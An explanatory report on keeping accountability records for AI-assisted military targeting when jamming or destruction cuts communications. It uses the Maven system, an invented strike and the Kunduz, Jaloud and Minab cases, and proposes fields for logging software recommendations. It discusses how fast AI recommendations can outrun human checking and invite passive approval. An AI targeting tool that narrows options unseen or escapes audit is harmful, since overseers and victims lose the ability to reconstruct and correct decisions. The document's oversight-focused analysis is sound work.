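# Preserving accountability records for AI-assisted targeting when communications fail

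## How an AI-assisted strike is decided and what records it leaves

AI-assisted targeting is the use of artificial intelligence to help armed forces find, choose and attack targets. The software sorts through drone video, satellite images and other intelligence, marks what looks like a military object, and may suggest how to strike it. An officer then decides whether to strike. If the strike kills civilians or hits the wrong building, an investigator or a court may later have to work out what happened. To do so, they need accountability records, which a force keeps so that a later reviewer can establish who decided what, on what information and under what authority.

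Much of this information now exists only as computer data, often on a machine close to the fighting. Enemy jamming can stop the data from leaving that machine, and an attack can destroy both the machine and the data.

### The steps of a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) defines targeting for the US military as choosing and ranking targets and matching a suitable response to each. A planned strike can take days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) puts the lead time for planning American air sorties at 72 hours. A strike on a target that has just appeared may take minutes. Both follow much the same steps, but in a fast strike one person may carry out several of them and write little down.

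A strike begins with a candidate target. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*, analysts must first establish what the object is, where it is, what it does and why it matters, and write a description of it. The candidate stays on a separate list until somebody validates it. Analysts also check it against the no-strike list, which names protected places, such as hospitals and schools, that forces may not attack without special authority. This step leaves a target folder and entries on the target lists. The U.S. Army's targeting manual includes a model folder. A folder can be badly out of date. According to *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026), a military database still listed a school at Minab in Iran as a military facility when American forces struck it in February 2026.

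Planners then choose a weapon (weaponeering) and prepare a collateral damage estimate (CDE), which forecasts harm to civilians and civilian objects. The two tasks affect each other, since a smaller bomb or a different hour may lower the estimate. *Targeting* (2018), a set of slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, gives an example of the resulting record. It fits on one screen and lists a target number, a short description, the weapon (a Mk-82 bomb), the desired effect, the types of intelligence behind the entry, and a casualty estimate of 250 by day and 12 by night. The entry ends by restricting the attack to night. Someone who later found only the attack order would see that restriction without the casualty estimates that explain it.

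Approval comes next. Under NATO doctrine, calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack. Before any engagement, the force must make a legal assessment of military necessity, distinction (telling military objectives from civilian ones), proportionality (weighing expected civilian harm against expected military advantage) and precautions. The approver's seniority depends on the target. In the American system, some sensitive targets go to the Secretary of Defense or the President for approval. The approval record should show who approved the strike, when, under what authority, and what that person had been shown. In practice, the record may be split among several sources, such as a form, a chat window, a radio recording and a click on a screen.

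The records of an attack include the order to the unit that fires, the messages exchanged on the way, data from the aircraft and its weapon, and usually video. Analysts use the video and other sources for the battle damage assessment, which covers what the weapon hit and its effects. Video from above shows damage to a roof much more clearly than it shows who was under it. The assessment may stay open for a long time because, according to *JP 3-60*, the effects of a strike can take days, weeks or months to determine.

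*JP 3-60* briefly describes a real attack that included most of these steps. On the night of 16 September 2003, intelligence sources detected a target outside a remote village in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan. Surveillance assets collected images for a collateral damage assessment. An AC-130 gunship identified the target, received clearance and fired, and the damage assessment recorded eight enemy dead. The account omits who gave the clearance and what that person knew, details that a lesson on doctrine doesn't need but that an investigator would ask about first.

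### What decision-support software does

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. Armed forces have used such tools for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program applies a fixed rule, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. Many newer systems rely on machine learning, in which the software derives patterns from large datasets, and people often struggle to follow how it turns an input into an output.

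An investigator can check the fuel calculation by hand, but to check a machine-learning recommendation, they need to know which version of the software was running, with what settings and on what data. A recommendation record therefore holds the inputs, version, settings and output for one recommendation.

The best-documented system of this type is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone footage than they could watch (Pigman, 2026, *AI at war*). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has pieced together how the system works from public demonstrations, interviews and company documents. According to its *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a strike runs roughly as follows.

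1. The system collects data from many feeds. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, put a yellow box around possible targets in live video or satellite pictures. Analysts review and validate the labels.
3. A user selects a target. The software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
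4. The user orders the strike and watches its effects through surveillance feeds on the same platform.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the software also passes strike requests through the chain of command for approval and can store battle damage assessments. It adapts the screen to each user's role and security clearance, so two officers who worked on the same strike may have seen different information, and a copy of the system's data would not show what either of them saw. Newer versions add large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so that users can ask questions in ordinary language. Those questions and answers may also have shaped a decision.

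Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reported in September that all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, use Maven. CSIS credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Probasco found that in exercises, a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. People can't write a memorandum for each decision at that pace, so the record will mostly be whatever the software saves automatically.

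A Pentagon official quoted by CSIS said the older workflow used eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Putting the work on one platform gives a reviewer fewer places to search and makes it easier to connect a detection with the order that followed. But more of the history is lost if the only copy of that platform's data is lost. CSIS describes Maven's screens and workflow in some detail but not its logging, so the public does not know how much of a decision a reviewer could reconstruct.

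### How this differs from an autonomous weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) say the main difference between these weapons and decision-support software is who carries out the decision. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Autonomous weapons also operate only in the attack phase, while decision-support software can contribute from the first target list to the damage assessment.

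Decision support should leave a record of a human approval for each strike. With an autonomous weapon, the main human decisions come earlier, when people set the target types and activate the weapon, so a reviewer may find no approval for the particular person or building that it hit. Blanchard and Bruun note that an autonomous weapon that doesn't need a constant link can operate where communications are slow or denied. A decision-support system, however, needs some working path from the data to the person and from the person to the weapon.

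Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. A record of a strike has to include the mode, because the name of the equipment alone doesn't show whether a person made the decision.

It is also unclear how much human approval means in practice. US policy still requires people to select all targets, but Defense One (2026), writing about the Iran war in March, argued that Maven lets the process run faster than people can check its steps. An approval record with a name and a time proves that somebody approved, but not that the person had time to think.

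### Logs, accountability records and evidence

A log is a list of events that a machine records automatically as it runs, usually so that technicians can find faults. It might show that a program started, that a model returned a result, or that a user account pressed a button. A log can record every event to the millisecond and still lack information that a reviewer needs. For example, if four officers share an account, the log does not show which of them pressed the button, and it probably does not show what authority that officer held.

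An accountability record connects such events to a person, the information in front of that person, and the authority to decide. It often includes log entries, but it can also include a handwritten note or the written delegation that allowed a particular officer to approve strikes.

Evidence is information that someone uses to support or dispute a claim in an inquiry. It can come from outside the force, and it need not have been made to document a targeting decision. A resident's phone video, a hospital register and bomb fragments can all be evidence. An accountability record becomes evidence once a reviewer relies on it, and others may then ask whether it is genuine and complete. An analyst may use a drone video to assess damage, and a year later an investigator may use the same video as evidence that civilians were present, if someone kept it.

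### Jamming, slow links and lost machines

Soldiers call communications degraded when links are jammed, intermittent, very slow or absent. An adversary jams a link by transmitting radio energy on the frequencies a force uses, so that receivers cannot pick out the signal. No data passes while the jamming is effective, but the data at either end remains intact, and a machine can send it once the jamming stops.

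A slow or intermittent link lets some data through, but small files are more likely to arrive than large ones. Suppose a link carries 2,400 bits a second. A text record of 2,000 bytes would take about seven seconds to send, while one minute of video at two million bits a second would take almost 14 hours. Headquarters might therefore receive the record of an approval on the day of the strike, but receive the video it was based on much later or never. If the link keeps dropping, messages may also arrive incomplete or out of order.

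If an explosion destroys a computer and its storage, restoring the communications link does not recover the data, and only copies held elsewhere survive. Capture can be worse in one respect, because the enemy then has the data and the force may have no copy.

Link failures also affect the information the software uses. A system that depends on outside feeds may keep showing the last data it received, and may miss a correction to the no-strike list. A reviewer therefore needs to know how old the information was when the software made its recommendation.

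### An invented strike

In this invented strike, these problems all occur in less than an hour. A brigade runs its targeting software in a command vehicle, which also holds the logs. Jamming cuts the vehicle's link to higher headquarters, but the brigade's short-range link to its own drone still works, so the strike can go ahead.

| Time | Event | Consequence for the records |
|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | Jamming begins | New records cannot reach headquarters |
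| 14:02 | The software recommends a building as a target | The vehicle holds the log of the recommendation |
| 14:06 | An officer approves the strike | The vehicle also holds the log of the approval |
| 14:11 | A drone strikes the building | Records of the attack exist only within the brigade |
| 14:25 | An enemy attack destroys the command vehicle | The logs in the vehicle are lost |
| 14:40 | The link returns | Headquarters can receive data again, but the vehicle has none to send |

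Reports later arrive that civilians died in the building.

The officer had four minutes between the recommendation and the approval. Any data the software took from headquarters was at least 12 minutes old when it made the recommendation. The log of the approval existed for 19 minutes, during which the vehicle could not have sent it to headquarters. Some record may survive elsewhere, perhaps in the drone's memory, on another vehicle's computer or in the officer's notebook, if the officer is alive. Headquarters should still have what it held before 13:50, including its target lists.

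Headquarters received nothing from the vehicle between 13:50 and 14:40. Jamming caused the silence for the first 35 minutes and the vehicle's destruction caused it for the last 15, but headquarters cannot tell from the silence alone when the cause changed.

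## What a review must establish and whether the law requires records

Once reports of civilian deaths arrive, somebody has to find out what the brigade in the invented strike did and why. An investigator would need answers to at least these questions:

1. What did the weapon hit, and whom did it kill or injure?
2. What did the brigade think the building was, and what information supported that view?
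3. What data did the software have, and what did it recommend?
4. Who approved the strike, under what authority, and what had that person seen?
5. How much civilian harm did the approver expect, and what military advantage?
6. Which checks did the staff make, and which others did they have time to make?
7. Did the attack match the approval, and did anyone learn anything before 14:11 that should have stopped it?

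Reviewers can answer much of the first question with evidence from outside the force, but for the others they must rely mostly on the brigade's records and its soldiers' memories.

### What different reviews have to prove

A state may review the same strike for several reasons, each of which requires different proof. A presentation of the Geneva Academy's *Guidelines on Investigating in Armed Conflict* (2019), which the academy produced with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists accountability, prevention, redress, military discipline and the effectiveness of operations.

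| Purpose | What the review has to show | Records that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | A particular person broke an order or procedure | The order or procedure in force, and that person's actions |
| Criminal liability | A particular person committed a crime with the intent or knowledge that the law requires | What that person saw, believed and decided |
| State responsibility | The conduct is the state's own and broke its international obligations | The planning, checks and information behind the strike, even if nobody can name the individual at fault |
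| Compensation | The force's strike harmed the claimant | The time, place and weapon, and proof of death, injury or damage |
| Learning | How the error arose and how to prevent another | Software versions, settings and data from many strikes, including those that harmed no civilians |

A German case involved two of these purposes. On 4 September 2009, a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that insurgents had hijacked near Kunduz. (The 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz is a separate case.) According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the insurgents had enlisted people from nearby villages to siphon off the fuel, and the bombs killed the applicant's two sons, aged twelve and eight, among others.

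Germany's federal prosecutor particularly wanted to clarify how the colonel had assessed the situation when he gave the order and how many people the bombs had killed or injured. The prosecutor believed the colonel's account that he had expected only insurgents at the tankers, and closed the case because the colonel had not intended to harm civilians. Nobody established the total number of victims. Germany still paid 5,000 dollars each to the families of 91 people killed and to 11 people injured, as ex gratia payments, made without accepting legal liability. Germany could make these payments without the finding about the colonel's state of mind that the criminal case depended on.

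### An argument for a duty to record

No treaty on armed conflict expressly requires a force to keep logs of its targeting software. The case for such a duty has to be built from other rules, in steps:

1. States must investigate suspected war crimes.
2. Whether an attack was lawful depends on what the commander knew, or should have known, at the time.
3. When a commander uses AI, part of that information exists only in the software.
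4. That information is lost unless the force records it.
5. States must therefore record it where feasible.

Each step is open to a serious objection.

### The duty to investigate

The Fourth Geneva Convention requires states to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches, the most serious violations it lists, and to bring them to court. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires states to make their commanders prevent breaches, suppress them where necessary and report them to the competent authorities. A commander who knows that subordinates have committed a breach must start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC's study of customary law treats the investigation of war crimes as a duty of every state.

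The main objection is that this duty is narrow and vague. It applies only when a crime is suspected, and an attack can kill civilians without being a crime. The treaties also give little guidance on how to investigate. The Geneva Academy presentation lists "implicit obligations" and a lack of detailed standards among the problems its guidelines address. A force could investigate a strike, find that no records exist, and close the case without clearly breaking any rule on how to investigate.

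European human rights law is more demanding. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has long read it as requiring an effective investigation when state agents kill someone. The duty continues during armed conflict. Khairullin's *ECHR, Jaloud v. The Netherlands* abridges the court's leading judgment on what the duty involves in practice, which concerns a shooting in Iraq. At about 2.45 a.m. on 21 April 2004, a car drove into a checkpoint and a Dutch lieutenant fired 28 rounds at it. Iraqi guards may have fired too. A passenger, Azhar Sabah Jaloud, died.

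The court ruled against the Netherlands in 2014 because of failings in its investigation. The Dutch appeal court never received the official record of the Iraqi guards' statements. The lieutenant obtained a list of the guards who fired and the number of rounds each used, but the list never reached the file. Military police were at the scene for more than six hours before anyone questioned the lieutenant, and nobody kept him apart from the other witnesses. The autopsy report was very short and had no pictures, and the bullet fragments went missing. The judges made allowances for the conditions in Iraq, but did not accept that these failings were inevitable.

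According to the judgment, authorities must take "the reasonable steps available to them to secure the evidence". The inquiry must also cover the planning and control of an operation where the case calls for it. In an AI-assisted strike, the software's recommendation is part of the planning.

The judgment's reach is disputed. Seven of the judges agreed with the result but objected to such close scrutiny of an investigation in an unstable country. They pointed out that the witnesses at the checkpoint were also guarding it, so separating them could have put people at risk. *Reflections on Jaloud v. the Netherlands*, an academic article, calls the consequences for military operations abroad "unclear and contested" and doubts that Dutch investigation policy will change.

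Jaloud's death at a checkpoint differed in many ways from an air attack on a military target. The Kunduz case was closer to the invented strike, and there the court found no violation. But the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights stresses in *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021) that the court still held that Germany had to investigate by the convention's standards. The court went further in *Case of Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), holding that Russia had no jurisdiction during the five days of active fighting with Georgia in 2008, yet finding that it had failed to investigate a photojournalist's death in that fighting.

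The first step of the argument is therefore well supported for European states, even for deaths in combat. The United States and Israel are not parties to the convention, so for their forces the argument must rely on the more limited rules of the law of armed conflict.

### What the commander knew or should have known

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. The article does not mention records. But compliance depends on the decision as it stood before the attack, so a reviewer has to find out what information the commander had and what more the staff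 could feasibly have obtained.

What an officer knew and what the officer should have known are separate questions. To answer the first, an investigator needs to know what was on the screen and what colleagues said. The second also requires information the officer never saw, such as a newer satellite picture left unopened in the same system. Criminal cases usually depend on actual knowledge or intent, but a state can be responsible for failing to make a feasible check even when every officer acted in good faith.

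One objection is that no record can capture a belief, and that officers who expect a review will write for the reviewer. The record of the Kunduz strike included an unreliable entry. Headquarters told the colonel's staff that it would send aircraft only if friendly troops were in contact with the enemy. The colonel then declared "troops in contact", although nobody was fighting at the tankers. Someone who later found only that declaration would have wrongly concluded that troops were fighting there.

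Logging could also encourage officers to passively approve whatever decision-support software recommends, a habit that Blanchard and Bruun warn about. If an officer rejects a recommendation and the decision turns out badly, the log will show the override, whereas an officer who accepts a bad recommendation can point to the software.

These are good reasons to design records carefully, but records are still necessary. The prosecutor in the Kunduz case had evidence beyond the colonel's word, including minutes of the radio traffic with the pilots and the aircraft's video from before and during the attack. The video supported the colonel's account, and the staff created neither record for the prosecutor's benefit. Material that equipment routinely captures during an operation is harder to shape than a form an officer fills in afterwards.

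Records can also protect an officer. In Jaloud's case, the European judges noted that a sound investigation is crucial to the defence of any soldier who faces prosecution. To make witnesses less defensive and help the force learn, American military aviation separates safety investigations, in which witnesses can speak under a promise of confidentiality, from the legal investigation of the same accident. A force could treat interviews about targeting software the same way while keeping the original logs available to both investigations.

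### Information that exists only in the software

A sceptic could argue that software adds nothing new to preserve, because it sorts video, images and reports that exist elsewhere. A force that keeps those sources and interviews the officer would then have what it needs. This is largely right for a program that applies a fixed rule, such as the fuel calculator in the previous section.

The case for relying on the original video is much weaker when software ranks targets by machine learning, because the video does not show which buildings the software left off the list, what confidence it assigned to its rankings, or which of 179 feeds it was using at the time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". For example, an officer shown three options may never learn that the software left out a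 fourth.

Human Rights Watch's briefing *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) identifies several reasons why people cannot trace such an output. Some are technical. A model may produce no readable account of its reasoning, or the output may result from how sensors, classifiers and screens interact. Others are institutional, such as classification and trade secrets, or procedural, such as missing documentation. A log can preserve the inputs and the output so that an expert can at least test the same version of the model on the same data, though it will not make the model's reasoning readable.

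In the Kunduz case, the colonel's belief that no civilians were present rested heavily on an informant, whom his staff questioned through an interpreter. Captain X., who carried the questions back and forth, later described the night to the prosecutor. If software had supplied that assessment, the people who read it could have told the prosecutor only what appeared on the screen. The prosecutor would have needed the recommendation record to find out why it appeared.

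### Loss, memory and feasibility

The fourth step, that the information is lost unless the force records it, is too strong. People remember things, other machines hold copies, and an engineer may be able to run the software again, though each of these has limits. The Dutch lieutenant could have compared accounts with other witnesses for more than six hours, although the court saw no suggestion that he did anything improper. A log made at the time of the shooting would not have changed during those hours. Running the software again requires the details that a recommendation record would hold.

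The stronger objection is military. A brigade under attack has little time, power or bandwidth to spare, and a duty to record could slow its decisions or add transmissions that help the enemy find it. The argument therefore supports only a duty on states to record what is feasible in the circumstances at the time. The European court similarly accepts that fighting may justify delaying an investigation or using less effective methods, but it still requires the authorities to take all reasonable steps.

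Feasibility also depends on the state's earlier choices. Human Rights Watch argues that if a force chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves little time for verification, it cannot use that lack of time to excuse poor precautions. The same reasoning can apply to records. A ministry that buys software without a log, or keeps the only copy in one vehicle, has created much of the difficulty itself. In the invented strike, jamming ruled out a copy at headquarters, but the brigade's ability to keep one nearby depended on what equipment the army had chosen months before.

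### From investigating to recording

Even if all four steps hold, the conclusion does not automatically follow, because a duty to secure evidence applies most naturally to evidence that already exists. In Jaloud's case, the statements, the list and the bullet fragments all existed before the authorities lost them or failed to pass them on. The judgment did not fault the Netherlands for sending soldiers on patrol without cameras. By analogy, a court might fault an army for deleting a software log, but not for using software that never created one.

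The reply is that the duty's purpose requires an investigation to be capable of showing whether the force used was justified. If a state adopts software whose part in a decision nobody can reconstruct, its own investigators may be unable to show this. Logging also has to be in place before a strike, because investigators cannot add a log afterwards. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that engineers should build in explainability and auditability from the outset, because commanders remain responsible for verifying targets whatever technology they use.

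This reply is a good argument for logging, but none of the judgments discussed here applied it to targeting software. It strongly supports a duty to keep what the software already saves once there is reason to suspect a crime, a duty that is clearest for European states. It also supports switching on a log that the software already offers, since doing so is a small burden. It is much less certain that existing law obliges a state to build or buy new recording equipment.

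Another objection is that a recommendation record may reveal an intelligence source, a sensor's limits or a company's trade secrets, and that an enemy who captures it could learn how the force finds its targets. But the Kunduz investigation shows that a state can keep a record secret and still use it. The prosecutor examined 164 folders from the defence ministry, along with the radio minutes and video. Most of the factual information was classified, so his office published a short press release in April 2010 and prepared a redacted version of the decision that October. Secrecy limited what the victims' families and the public could read, which is a real drawback, but the prosecutor could still read the file. The risk of capture is a reason to encrypt a record or limit its contents, and it applies equally to the targeting data that the force already carries.

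### Where current policies stop short

A government can order its forces to keep records without waiting for a court to decide whether the law requires them. Several recent texts come close to requiring this.

In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who wrote after the war in Iran had begun, the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to an assumption that such software leaves human judgment intact because a person still makes the decision.

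They propose amending the directive to make one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement that involves AI recommendations, so that an investigator would know whom to question first. Operators would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage, and the force would preserve logs and readable traces of the model's reasoning.

In December 2023 the Pentagon issued Instruction 3000.17, which required commands to assess reports that their operations had harmed civilians, and to respond to the harm, whether or not anyone suspected a violation of the law. This requirement covers many more strikes than the duty to investigate war crimes, so it fills part of the gap in the argument's first step. But the instruction deals mainly with harm and the response to it, not with the logs of software that recommended the target. The Pentagon has also cut the staff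 who assessed and responded to civilian harm.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful to use. During that legal review, a reviewer could ask whether the system keeps adequate records. It is not settled whether decision-support software counts as a means or method of warfare. A single review can also go out of date. Assaad and Dorsey note that Maven's own operators turned it from video analysis to targeting. A log that was adequate for checking labels on video might contain nothing about who approved a strike.

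The European Union's AI Act contains an express record-keeping rule of the kind that the law of armed conflict lacks. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in policing and employment, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, the logs must cover when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Similar requirements for targeting software would produce much of a recommendation record and some of an approval record.

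But the Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, though it could apply if an army used the same software for a civilian purpose such as disaster relief. European law can therefore require logs from software that matches faces for the police but not from software that recommends buildings for attack. The logging rule still weakens any claim that automatic logging is technically unusual, although police servers rarely have to work through jamming or artillery fire.

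International texts on military AI are broader but weaker. REAIM, a series of government-led summits on responsible military AI, produced its *Pathways to Action* in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The document covers military AI in general and states that decision-support systems should support human judgment, not replace it. It invites states and others to "maintain audit trails and documentation across the life cycle", and to consider digital forensics and clear processes for investigations after an action. This language is useful to a force that wants to justify spending on records, but it creates no legal duty and does not specify what an audit trail should contain, how long a force should keep it, or what should happen when a link fails.

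Political support is also limited. *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026), from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, reports that more than 40 states signed the document. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS in Singapore, says that the document drew less support than the documents from the first two summits, and that it is unclear whether there will be another summit.

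The older of two separate United Nations discussions, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concerns lethal autonomous weapons. Even a binding text on those weapons would not automatically cover software that advises an officer. Blanchard and Bruun describe three ways states could handle such decision-support software: add it to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, create a new process for it, or give it no separate treatment.

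The newer discussion covers military AI more widely. The General Assembly called for informal exchanges, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. In its briefing for them, Human Rights Watch asked states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they had safeguards in place, including a requirement that people can trace how each system was used. It also asked for a process to develop common practices on auditing and on reviews after an attack. States could use such a process to settle the details that *Pathways to Action* leaves open, including which records a force should keep when it cannot transmit them.

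## Recording what the software was given and what it recommended

A recommendation record should show someone who was not in the command vehicle what the software was given at 14:02 and what it recommended. For the invented strike, it might contain these entries.

| Field | Invented entry | Review question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source data, with dates | Database entry "vehicle depot", last checked 14 months earlier; drone video from 13:55 to 14:02; no-strike list received at 13:48 | What information supported the brigade's view of the building? |
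| Model and software version | Image model 4.2; ranking program 7.1 | How did the software arrive at its recommendation? |
| Settings and thresholds | Display candidates that score 0.80 or more; warn if nobody has checked an entry for 24 months | Which checks took place? |
| Prompt and retrieved documents | "List likely vehicle depots within 5 km"; two patrol reports | What data did the software have? |
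| Output | Building 14, its coordinates, the label "vehicle depot", no warnings | What did the software recommend, and did the attack match it? |
| Confidence score | 0.91 | How strong did the support for that view appear? |
| Alternatives | Building 9 (0.88); Building 22 (0.74, not displayed) | What else could the brigade have attacked, with what harm and advantage? |

Data provenance is the full history of an item: where it came from, who changed it, and who checked it and when. Source data therefore need more than one date. A satellite may have taken a picture on one day, an analyst last compared the database entry with the site on another, and the vehicle received its copy on a third. If the record keeps only the most recent date, old intelligence looks new. The vehicle received its no-strike list at 13:48, but headquarters might have compiled that list a week earlier.

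The record should also list every source the software could search and when it last reached each one. Suppose headquarters corrected the building's database entry at 13:55, after jamming had cut the link. The vehicle's record could not contain the correction, but it would show that the software last reached headquarters before 13:50, so a reviewer would know to ask headquarters what changed after that.

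The version entry must list the version of each part of the software, because one model may label objects in the video while a separate program ranks them, and a supplier can change one without changing the other. Settings can explain why something did not appear on the screen. In the table, the software warns about entries that nobody has checked for 24 months, so an entry 14 months old produced no warning. A reviewer could ask who chose 24 months and why.

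If the software includes a language model, the record must include the prompt, along with any standing instructions that the developer added and the user never saw. It must also include the documents the software retrieved. Many of these systems search a collection of documents, copy the passages that seem most relevant, and give them to the model with the user's question. The software in the table retrieved two patrol reports. A third report, about families moving into the building, might have ranked just below the cut-off, and the model would have answered without it. A reviewer can discover this if the record also lists the documents that narrowly missed the cut-off.

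The confidence score is easy to misread. It is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that the model computes for how well its input fits a category. A score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of being right only if tests have shown that the model's scores match how often it is right, and only for data similar to the test data. Even then, the score covers only whether a label such as "vehicle depot" is correct, not whether people are sheltering in the depot.

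The alternatives also matter legally, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires a force choosing between military objectives that offer a similar advantage to attack the one that endangers civilians least. If Building 9 stood in an empty field and scored 0.88, a reviewer would want to know why the brigade attacked Building 14 instead.

### Why running the software again is not enough

Keeping all this for every recommendation takes storage and engineering work. Keeping only the software and running it again if a strike goes wrong might take less of both, but the second run may differ from the first for several reasons.

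After a force hits the wrong building, its staff have good reason to correct the database entry that misled them. If an investigator then runs the software on the corrected database, it may no longer recommend the building. The investigator can avoid this problem if the database keeps all its earlier versions and the recommendation record identifies the one the software used.

Suppliers also update their software, sometimes because of the strike under review. After the Minab strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people had missed, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). If an investigator ran the updated Maven on data from February and it flagged the school, this would not show that the version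 used in February had flagged it.

Language models add a further difficulty because they can give different answers to the same input. A model writes its answer piece by piece, usually picking at random among the likely continuations at each step. An operator can turn this randomness off, but small differences may remain because computers round numbers. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 to 0.3 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.6. A large model performs billions of such sums, and their order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too.

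A rerun is still useful to an investigator who has the record. An expert could restore the recorded version and inputs, run the model 100 times, and count how often it recommends Building 14. The expert could then remove the old database entry and repeat the test to find out how much the recommendation depended on it. These tests show how the model tends to behave, but only a record made at 14:02 can show what it recommended then.

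### Full copies and pointers

The largest inputs are pictures and video. Seven minutes of drone video at two megabits per second takes up about 105 megabytes. The text in the record (the database entry, prompt, patrol reports, settings and output) might take up 20 kilobytes.

To save space, the software can store a hash of the video in the record, together with the place where the video is kept. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if the data change. A common type takes up 32 bytes, whatever the size of the file. If someone later produces a video, an investigator can compute its hash and check that it is the same file the software used. (A later section explains how hashes can also protect the log itself.)

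Nobody can rebuild a video from its hash. In the invented strike, the drone video went to the command vehicle, so the pointer in the record leads to a disk that the enemy destroyed at 14:25. Even if a copy of the record survived on another vehicle, the investigator would learn only that the software had used some video, not what it showed. If the drone's memory still held the same file, the hash would confirm the match. A re-compressed version would have a different hash, even if it looked identical.

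A pointer can fail without an attack. The storage system may delete old video on a schedule, or staff may overwrite a database entry, and the old hash will no longer match. In the second case, the investigator learns that the entry has changed but not what it used to contain.

Hashes are much more useful when a few possible originals are stored elsewhere. If headquarters has kept its last three versions of the no-strike list, an investigator can hash each one and compare it with the recorded hash to find out which version the vehicle was using.

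A sensible compromise is to copy the text in full, keep a few stills or a short clip from the video, and store only hashes of the rest. The record should list at least two places that hold each large file. A brigade with plenty of storage could keep everything, but full copies give more intelligence to an enemy who captures the machine.

### The old database entry at Minab

American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds with two Tomahawk cruise missiles on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Iranian state media reported 182 dead. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

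The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building was once part of that base, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* says it became a school sometime between 2013 and 2016. A 2018 satellite picture showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Bloomberg.

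In 2019 an American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the authoritative database from which the military develops its strike targets. Analysts looked at the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. A letter from 25 senators, published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff in *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026), repeats this account but takes it from press reports. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes it to the Los Angeles Times but also mentions the Defense Intelligence Agency's answer to questions from Bloomberg. Erfan says Bloomberg discovered the note, so all these accounts probably come from a single Bloomberg story and do not confirm one another.

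The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. According to The Decoder, at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the label that Central Command used, and The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that the label still marked the building as a military target. A former senior defence official quoted by Reader Supported News said that specialists designate a building years in advance, and that nobody may look at the entry again until a commander considers a strike.

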